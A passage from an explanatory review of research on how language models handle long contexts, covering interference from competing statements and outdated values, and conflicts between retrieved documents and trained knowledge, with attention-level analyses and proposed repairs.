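Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance, because masked tokens can't take attention from the evidence. But one of their own results makes this doubtful. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked tokens but only 19.4 with visible spaces. If masking only removed a distraction, it should have done no more damage than the visible spaces did.

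The spaces hurt the performance of larger commercial models less. GPT-4o lost no points on the addition task and at most 8.5 points on GSM8K. The figures for Claude are less reliable because its rows for addition and programming are identical, which is probably a copying error.

Du and colleagues also tested a repair. The model first repeats the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only this information and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, the repair raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about sets of documents. The repair works only if the model can find the relevant information, and its success doesn't show whether length or competing text caused the errors, because the new prompt removes both.

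### The secret code of the river

Liu kept the length fixed and varied the content. Each context contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the river's code. Liu compared four versions of every context:

- The short version contained only the evidence and the question.
- In the neutral version, the evidence stood among random numbers, random words or repetitions of one sentence.
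- The competing version used statements of the same form as the evidence, such as a code for some other noun.
- The masked version contained filler that the model could not attend to, with all positions preserved.

Liu measured the loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the correct code fell from the short version. The table shows the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, with random numbers as the neutral and masked text.

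| Version | Loss | Share of the original probability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Masked | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing | 4.76 | 0.9% |

This model's accuracy with neutral text stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but it was between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing statements of the same total length. Three of the other four models also lost almost no accuracy with neutral text, though Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had fallen to 0.91 by 2,048 tokens.

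### Which code is the right one?

Liu drew the nouns in the competing statements at random from a list of 51, so most were not about the river, but some gave a different code for it. These conflicting statements caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a conflicting statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements about other nouns made little difference, even though they had the same form as the evidence.

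Most of the measured loss of 4.76 would remain however well the model read the text, because nothing in the task, as Liu describes it, marks one river code as correct. A context of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 competing codes on average, so even a perfect reader could only guess among about 51. Giving each code the same probability would result in a loss of about ln 51, or 3.9.

With a single rival, giving both codes equal probability would produce a loss of 0.69. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a loss of 1.37 at 2,048 tokens, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the loss. But the accuracy of 0.11 to 0.21 is poor evidence that the model failed to find an answer it could have identified. In real documents, a date or the order of messages often shows which value is valid, as when a user corrects an earlier value.

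The experiment shows that thousands of tokens of neutral text can do almost no harm to simple retrieval. It does not show how much harm similar but compatible statements do in long inputs, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one competing statement.

### Attention left on the evidence

Liu also measured attention to the evidence, using the eight heads that attended most to it in the short version for each model and setting. The measure, $a^*$, is the average share of attention these heads gave to the evidence from the last token of the question. It was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short version, depending on the model, and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing statements.

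In 126,473 trials with contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of $1/a^*$ explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of context length explained only 2 to 8 per cent. With contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance in two models, and length explained 2 to 3 per cent.

Much of attention's predictive power comes from contexts with competing statements. In contexts without them, attention explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variance, although there was also much less loss to explain. Once Liu accounted for how much attention the evidence received, the number of competing statements added little to the prediction. This would be expected if competing statements cause the loss by drawing attention away from the evidence, but Liu did not test this by changing the attention.

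In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed close to zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Attention to the evidence could apparently fall by around half from its usual level before the model's answers got worse. The other models had different thresholds.

### Why masking is a poor test of length

Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy again fell, by about 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. On the retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 0.96 to 0.99 with the neutral filler text visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. Visible text of that length did almost no harm, so length can't explain the loss in the masked version.

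The likely cause is the gap in positions. During training, when a fact is 30,000 positions back, there is always text in between. Masking hides that text but keeps the distance, so the model receives a kind of input it did not learn to process.

Spaces also seem to be a poor substitute for neutral text. On MMLU with 4,096 tokens of input, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5 per cent with neutral filler, 53.9 per cent with masked filler and 36.0 per cent with spaces, compared with 59.1 per cent without filler. Long runs of spaces are rare in ordinary text, which may be why they lower the score so much.

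These results weaken the case that length alone harms performance, without refuting it. Du and colleagues mainly tested reasoning, while Liu's central experiment only required models to copy a number. Liu accepts that length may affect reasoning and did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens. The retrieval results also come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

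### Related passages without a contradiction

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) avoided the problem of several valid answers in *The First Drop of Ink*. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that answered a question and many that did not. Some of the others were hard distractors, Wikipedia passages that a search had matched to the question. A second model removed any that contained the answer. The rest were random Wikipedia passages or repeated simple sentences about green grass and blue sky. The researchers kept the total length fixed and changed the proportion of hard distractors.

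Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors in the added text rose from zero to 10 per cent, then more slowly as it rose to 100 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, in one test with 128,000 tokens, 58 per cent of the total loss came from that first tenth, compared with the 10 per cent expected if every distractor did equal harm. Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest of the three models whose full curves the paper shows for this length, followed the same pattern.

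The softmax formula accounts for this shape. If a fraction *p* of the added text consists of hard distractors, the weight on the evidence is approximately

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)a+pb+c}$$

where *a* is the contribution the added text would make to the denominator if it were all easy, *b* the contribution if it were all hard, and *c* the contribution of the question and instructions. In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference in scores implied that a hard token contributes about 340 times as much as an easy one. In a very long context, where *a* and *b* dominate, making a tenth of the text hard would then divide the evidence's weight by about 35. Making the other nine tenths hard would divide it by only about 10 more.

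Gao and colleagues tried to increase attention to the evidence by dividing all attention scores by 0.9 before the softmax, which enlarges the differences between them. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors, probably because the model had not been trained with scores of that size.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) reports a similar effect of content. Replacing the closest competing passages with ones that matched the question less well helped models recover the answer, even though the number of passages stayed the same and their total length nearly so. In both studies the text still contained an answer to the question, so competing passages can do harm without any contradiction.

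### When shortening helps

Length also mattered once a context contained many hard distractors. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens and removed passages in two series. In the first, four fifths of the distractors were hard, and the researchers removed only hard ones. In the second, four fifths were random, and they removed only random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens. Only near 27,000 tokens did the first series give better results. By then it had almost no hard distractors left, while the second series had almost only hard ones.

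Competition from related passages does not easily explain the second series. It contained about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors throughout, yet removing random passages still helped. If random passages drew as little attention as the sentences about grass and sky, removing them should have barely changed the evidence's weight. Either random Wikipedia text competes for attention more than those sentences do, or length itself hurts performance. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not include a version of the series with neutral filler.

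The researchers also shortened contexts while keeping the proportion of hard distractors at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Accuracy improved as the contexts became shorter, and the proportion made little difference. But shortening a context at a fixed proportion also removes most of its hard distractors, so the improvement may not be due to length alone.

Neither length nor competition alone explains these failures. When the task is to copy a fact, neutral text does little harm in the small models that Liu tested, while related passages do harm even at a fixed length. In a context already full of related passages, removing a few of them helps no more than removing other text. Keeping nearly all of them out helps more, but this is hard with a search system because it selects passages that resemble the question.

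### What long-context scores leave out

Developers often demonstrate long-context ability with the basic needle test, on which models score nearly perfectly. The question usually shares words with the needle, and the surrounding text contains no competing statement, so the test omits the conditions that are hardest for models.

Two newer tests are harder. In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model has to retrieve the response to a particular one, such as the third. In Graphwalks, the input describes a network of connected points, and the model has to find those reachable from a given starting point. As Chroma points out, a longer Graphwalks input means a larger network and so a harder problem, which means a falling score could reflect either the added length or the added difficulty. MRCR always includes competing requests,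 so its scores don't show how a model would do with the same amount of neutral text.

A test that separates these causes would keep the question and the position of the evidence fixed, and compare neutral with competing text at each length. Liu recommends that any claim about length include such a comparison with visible neutral text. Chroma's comparison lacks this control and covers only commercial models available up to July 2025, so it does not show how much length alone would reduce the performance of the leading models of late 2026.

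## Facts that change during a conversation

A user tells an assistant that visual material suits them best, and a few messages later says they prefer reading. Both statements stay in the context. Near the end of the conversation, the user adds that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When the user then asks which learning style they chose in their most recent update, Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual" instead of "reading".

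*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and uses the terms "old-value error" and "stale binding" for the mistake of answering with an outdated value of the right variable. The order of the messages shows which value is valid, unlike in Liu's river codes, so a careful reader can always find it.

Psychologists call this kind of disruption proactive interference, in which older information makes newer information harder to recall. The reverse is called retroactive interference.

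### Forty-six values that keep changing

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: seascape". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and updates to different categories alternated at random. At the end, the models had to give the latest value in every category.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 50 to 100 updates lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. At 400 updates, the largest models still gave many correct answers, while nearly all the medium-sized ones scored zero. When the order was not random, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to near zero.

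More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun kept the stream at a fixed length and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost always when asked about two of the 46 categories, but less than 5 per cent of the time when asked about all of them. Length alone can't explain the errors, although this test varied the number of questions, not the number of old values.

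Longer values also reduced accuracy. With 20 updates per category, every model scored below 40 per cent when each value was ten words joined together. Wang and Sun conclude from the similar curves that models have a single limited capacity to resist interference, comparable to human working memory. But similar curves can have different causes, and a ten-word value is also harder to copy without a mistake.

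With 100 updates per category, telling a model to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and wrong answers then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting an invented exchange worked better. The user asks for the current values, the assistant replies with made-up ones, and the user announces a new list. With this exchange inserted 120 updates before the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per category as it otherwise did with 30 to 45. However, the exchange leads the model to discount everything before it, including facts that are still true.

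### The first value or the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used nearly the same task to compare the two kinds of interference. They tested 39 models on streams with 3 to 300 values per category and asked for either the first value or the latest.

With 50 values per category, the models named the first value correctly 96.0 per cent of the time on average. That average fell to 72.9 per cent with 100 values and 24.6 per cent with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 per cent with 3 values to 3 per cent with 300. Chattaraj and Raj also scored each model on each question, based on the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0.

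People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new information disrupting old information more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that models favour early text because every later token can attend to it, but they did not look inside any model. The first values may also be easier to find because the stream opens with one for each of the 46 categories, whereas the latest values are scattered among the shuffled updates.

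The researchers classified about 15,000 wrong answers, including some from 15 further models with incomplete data.

| Type of error | Asked for the first value (%) | Asked for the latest value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8 | 42.5 |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0 | 56.1 |
| A value from another category | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A value that never appeared | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8 | 0.7 |

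Chattaraj and Raj describe the first column as passive failure and the second as active intrusion by old values. But the columns differ by only about 10 points, and both kinds of error are common in each.

### Old values or a long text

In Guo and colleagues' basic test, a text assigns a variable several values in turn, and unrelated lines pad it to a fixed length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right when the variable had only one value. With two old values, its accuracy was 91 per cent in texts of 20 lines and 70 per cent in texts of 80 lines. With eight, it was 51 per cent in the shorter texts and 38 per cent in the longer ones. Longer texts made the problem worse but were not its only cause. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

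Larger models handled more updates. Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o still made some errors with 64 old values in 320 lines, but none on matched prompts without competing updates.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar comparison using an agent's stored memories. Replacing one unrelated memory with an obsolete fact reduced a Qwen2.5 model's correct answers from all 74 to 33, and a Qwen3 model's to 65. In one case, the newer statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and the older one named Pierre Beaumarchais. Beaumarchais did write the play, so the model's training may have favoured the older statement.

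Guo and colleagues' benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), also contains 1,200 dialogues about preferences in food, music and learning. A program classifies each answer as the current value, an old value, a value of another variable, or something else. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value 471 times and an old one 589 times.

Half of these dialogues mention an old value again near the question, in sentences such as "I am still thinking about visual when I compare options for my learning style." A reader could take such a sentence as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues replaced these sentences with statements that the old value was no longer current, the share of dialogues in this half where Qwen answered with the old value fell from 84.8 to 25.5 per cent. GPT-4o's share fell from 19.0 per cent to zero. Many of the original errors therefore depended on ambiguous wording.

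To isolate the effect of position, they then moved the unambiguous statement without changing any of the messages. Qwen gave an old value in 14.8 per cent of dialogues when the statement was far from the question and in 36.7 per cent when it was near, while GPT-4o never gave one. Repeating an old value can evidently make Qwen answer with it, even when the sentence that repeats it explicitly rejects it.

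The format of a test can hide these errors. Qwen answered about 70 per cent of a separate set of preference questions correctly, whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. But 82 per cent of its wrong written answers gave an old preference, compared with 29 per cent of its wrong choices from the list.

### The current value can still be read

A model can answer with an old value even when the current one is still readable from its internal state. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the current value from the final-layer vector at the position where the answer begins. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly reassigned labels, the range was 3.2 to 6.4 per cent.

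The vector therefore still contains the information, although the probe scores about 7 points lower than when the model answers correctly, and the model does not necessarily use it. The probe was trained on dialogues built by the same rules, and half of those dialogues contained the ambiguous repetition.

Guo and colleagues also pushed the final-layer vector towards the current value and away from the competing one. This removed the original type of error more often than an equally large random push did, by 39.5 points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. Pushing in the middle layers had almost no effect. The test requires knowing the right answer, so it shows only that the answer can still change at the last layer.

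### One current value against several old ones

Old values may compete with the current one for attention, as the rival lockers did with locker 47. Suppose an attention head gives the current value a score of 2.0 and each of four old values a score of 1.5. The current value's share of the attention on these five values is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+4e^{1.5}}\approx0.29$$

It beats each old value, which gets 0.18, but together the old values hold 71 per cent. With *k* old values that all score Δ below the current one, its share is

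$$\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the current value's attention score is 0.5 higher than each old value's, it receives 62 per cent of the attention when there is one old value and 9 per cent when there are sixteen. To keep half of the attention against *k* old values, it needs a lead of at least ln *k*, which is 1.4 for four old values and 5.5 for 256.

Guo and colleagues use this calculation in a theoretical one-layer model, where the chance of answering with a value equals its attention weight. In the example, that model would fail to give the current value 71 per cent of the time. But in most of their experiments the models always chose the most probable token, so the current value would still be chosen, as locker 47 was over three different lockers. A wrong answer therefore requires some old value to gain more support than the current one, and having many old values isn't enough by itself.

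Position can also affect which value a model selects. With rotary embeddings, an attention score depends on distance through a sum of waves, so a nearer value does not always score higher. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a single wave that repeats every 10 positions. A current value at distance 1 is about six times as likely to be selected as an old one at distance 5. Moving both five positions further away reverses the odds, even though the current value is still nearer. Real attention heads combine many waves and can learn to favour recent text, but the embedding alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

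### What attention does in real models

Guo and colleagues added up the attention that each head gave to old and current assignments, and calculated the share that went to the old ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly, after an adjustment for prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points and could be zero.

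They call the shift towards old values attention drift. It also appeared in five models when dialogues that contained an update were compared with dialogues of the same length without one. Drift occurred even when the answer was correct, so it doesn't always lead to an error.

To test what causes the errors, the researchers took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and made a second version of each by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. The old values stayed in place but belonged to other variables, and Qwen answered correctly. The researchers then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the current value's lead over the old value each copy restored.

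| Component copied from the successful run | Lead restored (%) |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2 |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3 |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1 |
| Query at the last position | 11.2 |

The late residual stream already contains most of the successful run's answer, so its high figure is unsurprising. The key results are more informative, since replacing the old assignments' keys restored half of the lead, while replacing the current assignment's key made the result worse. The model seems to select old values because their keys match the question too well. But the replacement keys came from assignments to other variables, so the results also show that the model uses the variable's name to select a value.

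Guo and colleagues traced attention heads in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that makes the same errors. One head put 0.57 of its attention on the current value when the model was right and 0.08 when it was wrong. Its ability to copy a value it attended to hardly differed between the two cases. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4 per cent of errors on new examples, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 per cent.

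In this small model, the answer often depended on text that came after the update. Correcting the current assignment's key prevented 93 per cent of the errors when the question immediately followed the update, but only 9 per cent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came between them.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) examines errors that instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters made in ordinary task conversations. Masking the outdated statement corrected some of these errors, so that statement caused some of them, though not necessarily most. Masking the current statement severely hurt performance.

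Selecting the latest value also seems to require a different mechanism from finding a single fact. Guo and colleagues ranked Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads by how often they copied a fact that appeared once, and then by how strongly they selected the latest of several assignments. The two rankings had a correlation of about zero. A model with good retrieval heads can therefore still return an outdated value.

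### Redirecting attention or repeating the answer

Guo and colleagues used these findings to design a repair called attention routing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program first finds the current and old values in the dialogue. It then changes the attention scores in selected heads at the last position of the prompt, adding a number β to the scores of the current value and subtracting β from those of the old ones. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's attention weight to each old value's by $e^{2\beta}$.

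The fixed version uses the same β every time, while the adaptive version picks β for each prompt so that the ratio of the current value's attention to that of the old values combined reaches a target. In the example with four old values, this ratio starts at 0.41. Raising it to a target of e⁴, or about 55, requires a β of 2.44 and increases the current value's share from 29 to 98 per cent.

The researchers compared routing with a reminder message that states the current value just before the question. The table shows accuracy on 960 dialogues that they had not used to choose heads and settings.

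| Model | Routing method | No repair (%) | Routing (%) | Reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | adaptive | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | adaptive | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | adaptive | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | adaptive | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | adaptive | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | fixed | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

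Routing did better than the reminder in both Llama models and Gemma, but worse in Mistral and all three Qwen models. Adaptive routing preserved at least 98 per cent of the answers that were already correct. Applying the change to random positions had almost no effect, and reversing its direction lowered accuracy, so the gain depends on which values receive the attention.

Llama-3.1-8B still failed on about a third of the dialogues after a message had stated the right answer, so a correct note in the context may not be enough for every model. But routing is far from a practical tool, because the program that finds the current value could answer the question itself. That program also relies on the fixed phrases of these dialogues and has a special rule for the ambiguous repetitions. Routing also requires access to the model's internals, which adding a reminder does not.

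### Which old value comes back

The studies disagree about whether the first or the most recent old value is more likely to replace the current one. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value in Guo and colleagues' basic test with eight old values, it chose the most recent one 44 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance, and never chose the first. Wang and Sun also found that after few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the current one. As updates accumulated, the errors spread to earlier values, including the first ones, and models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

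Chattaraj and Raj report the opposite for short streams. When a category had three values, wrong answers about the latest value had an average position of 0.12, where 0 is the start of the category's history and 1 is its end. With more values, the average moved towards the middle, as it would if models chose at random. The models answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly with three values, so the errors at that length may come mainly from a few weak models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, which scored almost zero on latest values overall.

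The tasks also differ, as Guo and colleagues asked for one variable, while the other two studies asked for all 46 categories at once. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, repetition mattered more than order. When a later message mentioned an old value again, at least 94.5 per cent of the answers that gave an old value gave that one.

### Whether size or reasoning helps

In Wang and Sun's tests, old values interfered less with larger models' answers, while the length of a model's context window made no difference. Model size and context length together explained 26 per cent of the variation between models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49 per cent of the variation in scores for recalling the first value, but only 6 per cent for the latest value, which was not statistically significant.

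However, Chattaraj and Raj's estimates of model size are doubtful. Developers of commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, and they assign 1,760 billion parameters to both GPT-4.1 and its smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano. Such errors could hide an effect of size, although the same estimates did predict the scores for first values.

The older results on reasoning are discouraging. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with versions that answer directly, and only one of the reasoning models did better. Chattaraj and Raj found that reasoning models were among the best at recalling first values but did poorly on the latest. o1's score of 22.0 is what a model would get if it got everything right with 3 values per category and nothing right with 10 or more. A drop this sudden may reflect unfinished answers more than interference, although the researchers excluded sessions in which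 they could extract fewer than half of the values. Wang and Sun's reasoning models also ran out of space for their answers at about 100 updates.

Newer models do much better when they have to report only one value, even if it has changed many times. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 long conversations in which an identifier, such as that of a storage bin, changed 256 times. Limited to one sentence of reasoning, GPT-4o gave the current identifier in 4 conversations and an old one in the other 32. With longer reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34.

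### When each change depends on the last

A model can find the latest value of a preference while ignoring every earlier one. But if someone swaps the contents of two boxes, the model needs to know what each box held before to work out what it holds now. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats swaps as harder than assignments of a new value.

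Guo and colleagues tested this harder kind of change with logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release system. Sixteen slots each hold one item. Each operation cycles the items in two, three or four slots, but it counts only if it is marked as both committed and part of production. The models received the starting positions, the rules and the whole log in the prompt, and had to identify the item now in a certain slot without using tools.

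| Model | Correct from the full log | Correct from a list of the final contents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Guessing would give 2 or 3 correct answers. Nine of Opus's failures were responses that reached the 128,000-token limit without an answer, so it was right in 18 of the 31 cases it finished. Sol finished every response.

Opus's 13 wrong answers all named an item that had been in the slot before. This is weak evidence of an old-value error, because each slot's contents change hundreds of times among only 16 items, so almost any wrong item will have been there at some point. One trace shows a different problem. Opus followed the item backwards through 210 correct moves, misread one cycle and then tracked the wrong slot. At that rate, a full trace would take about 280 moves. If a single slip makes the answer wrong, one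 slip in every 190 moves would be enough to reduce accuracy to 9 in 40.

Other tests with models of the same generation show similar losses. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can give the complete state of a small simulated world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95 per cent of the time after one event and 13 per cent after 64. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) used inputs of 512,000 tokens, in which models had to follow balls under moving cups, piles of coins or orders in a market. Sol, Opus 4.8 and other leading models recalled facts nearly perfectly, but on these three tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Models trained to reason often did worse than the base models they came from, partly because they used up their output limit.

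Some logs are easier. Guo and colleagues also gave four reasoning models up to 96 instructions about bookings and schedules, some of which changed or withdrew earlier ones. The models chose the best plan in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and none of the plans that the researchers could interpret was wrong. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, only checked the benchmark's labels. It found the current value in all 50 dialogues it read, but these contained at most four old values.

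Stating the current facts from time to time may help with long logs. Sol had failed on all four pilot logs, but it answered all four correctly when the researchers inserted a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. The earlier log was still in the context.

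## A document that contradicts what the model learned in training

Argentina were the men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match will name the wrong team unless its context includes newer information. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this example to show why a model should sometimes rely on its context over its training. But documents can also be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes how Google's search engine gave users advice in May 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce, which came from a joke on a forum.

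When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can err by ignoring a correct document or by adopting a false one. If a conversation contains both an old and a new value, their order shows which is current, but knowledge from training usually has no such marker. A model that always followed its documents would never ignore a correct one but would adopt every false claim, so a test that measures only one of these errors can reward a model for making the other.

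### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both errors with more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, years, Olympic records, names and places. The researchers paired each question with an excerpt that contained the answer, then altered that answer by graded amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with anything from a similar name to a comical one. They asked each question with and without the excerpt.

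One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no document.

| Dose in the document | Multiple of the reference dose | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the correct document. It rejected the tenfold dose but repeated the one that was 50 per cent too high, an error a reader is also less likely to notice. When it rejected a document, it went back to its own wrong answer of 20. Distance from that answer doesn't fully explain its choices, because it rejected 12, which is closer to 20 than the 45 it repeated.

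The next table covers all the questions. The first two columns of figures show cases where only the model's own answer was right, and the last shows cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Adopted the false value (%) | Kept its own right answer (%) | Kept its own wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 7.4 |
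| Llama-3-8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 5.7 |

All six models followed false documents far more often than they ignored correct ones. This may be partly because the standard prompt told them to "use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question". When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to use its reasonable judgement, it followed the documents less often. How often the models follow false documents also depends on how large the alterations are, and the test contains many more false documents than a normal search would return.

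### Size of the change and confidence in the answer

The further a document's value was from a model's own answer, the less likely the model was to adopt it. However, some of the benchmark's reference answers are doubtful. For example, it gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second. GPT-4o adopted an altered time about ten times as long, which was closer to being possible.

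Models also followed the document less when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its answer when it answered without the document. For every 10-point increase in this probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of question.

They used this pattern to design a repair, which compares the model's answers with and without the document and keeps the one with the higher probability. Answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities, so an improved version compares percentiles instead. The improved version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. It cut the rate of adopting false documents from 30.4 to 10.7 per cent, but raised the rate of ignoring correct ones from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. (These rates are lower than those in the table,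 apparently because they are shares of a larger set of questions.) For Llama-3-8B, the rate of ignoring correct documents rose from 2.1 to 18.8 per cent.

### A false sentence or a coherent passage

Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on how the document presents it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an influential 2021 study that replaced names in documents and found that models mostly kept to their trained knowledge. Later research attributed this result to the crude replacements, and found that models readily accepted false evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

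Fouilhé and colleagues tested this on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with single sentences such as "The capital of Poland is London", then used passages of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. The passages made the false answer more likely in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Larger models generally relied more on trained knowledge, although this varied between model families. This is partly because small models have less knowledge to rely on. The smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement, so they were not overriding what they knew when they followed the document.

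The wording of the question could matter more than the model's size. Replacing "What is the capital of Poland?" with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat false documents in general.

### Memory heads and context heads

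Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for where the two answers compete inside the model. They gave two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?"

Feed-forward blocks in the early layers added information to the words of the prompt, including "France". Attention heads in the later layers then carried a possible answer to the last position. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention from the last position to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected. But blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely, so the false sentence had also helped the model recall the right answer.

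Jin and colleagues used the term "memory heads" for the heads that supported "Paris" and "context heads" for those that supported "Rome". To find the heads to switch off, they replaced the false capital with an unknown token and patched one head's output from this run into the original run. They then measured how the balance between the two answers changed.

They then switched off the heads that opposed the answer they wanted. In tests on capitals with eight models of up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. Switching off the heads that opposed the document's answer raised its share from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. Switching off the heads selected on capitals also worked for other facts, though often less well. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of memorised answers from 42.2 to 74.4 per cent on questions about official languages,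 but only from 37.2 to 50.9 per cent on questions about countries. Jin and colleagues did not measure what else the models lost.

### Heads that switch sides

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) challenged the idea that a head belongs permanently to one group. They switched off heads in Gemma-2b one at a time and measured how this changed the probability of the false answer.

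Switching off one attention head raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 when the prompt contained a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt contained a coherent false passage. The head had therefore supported the memorised answer in the first case and the document's answer in the second. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

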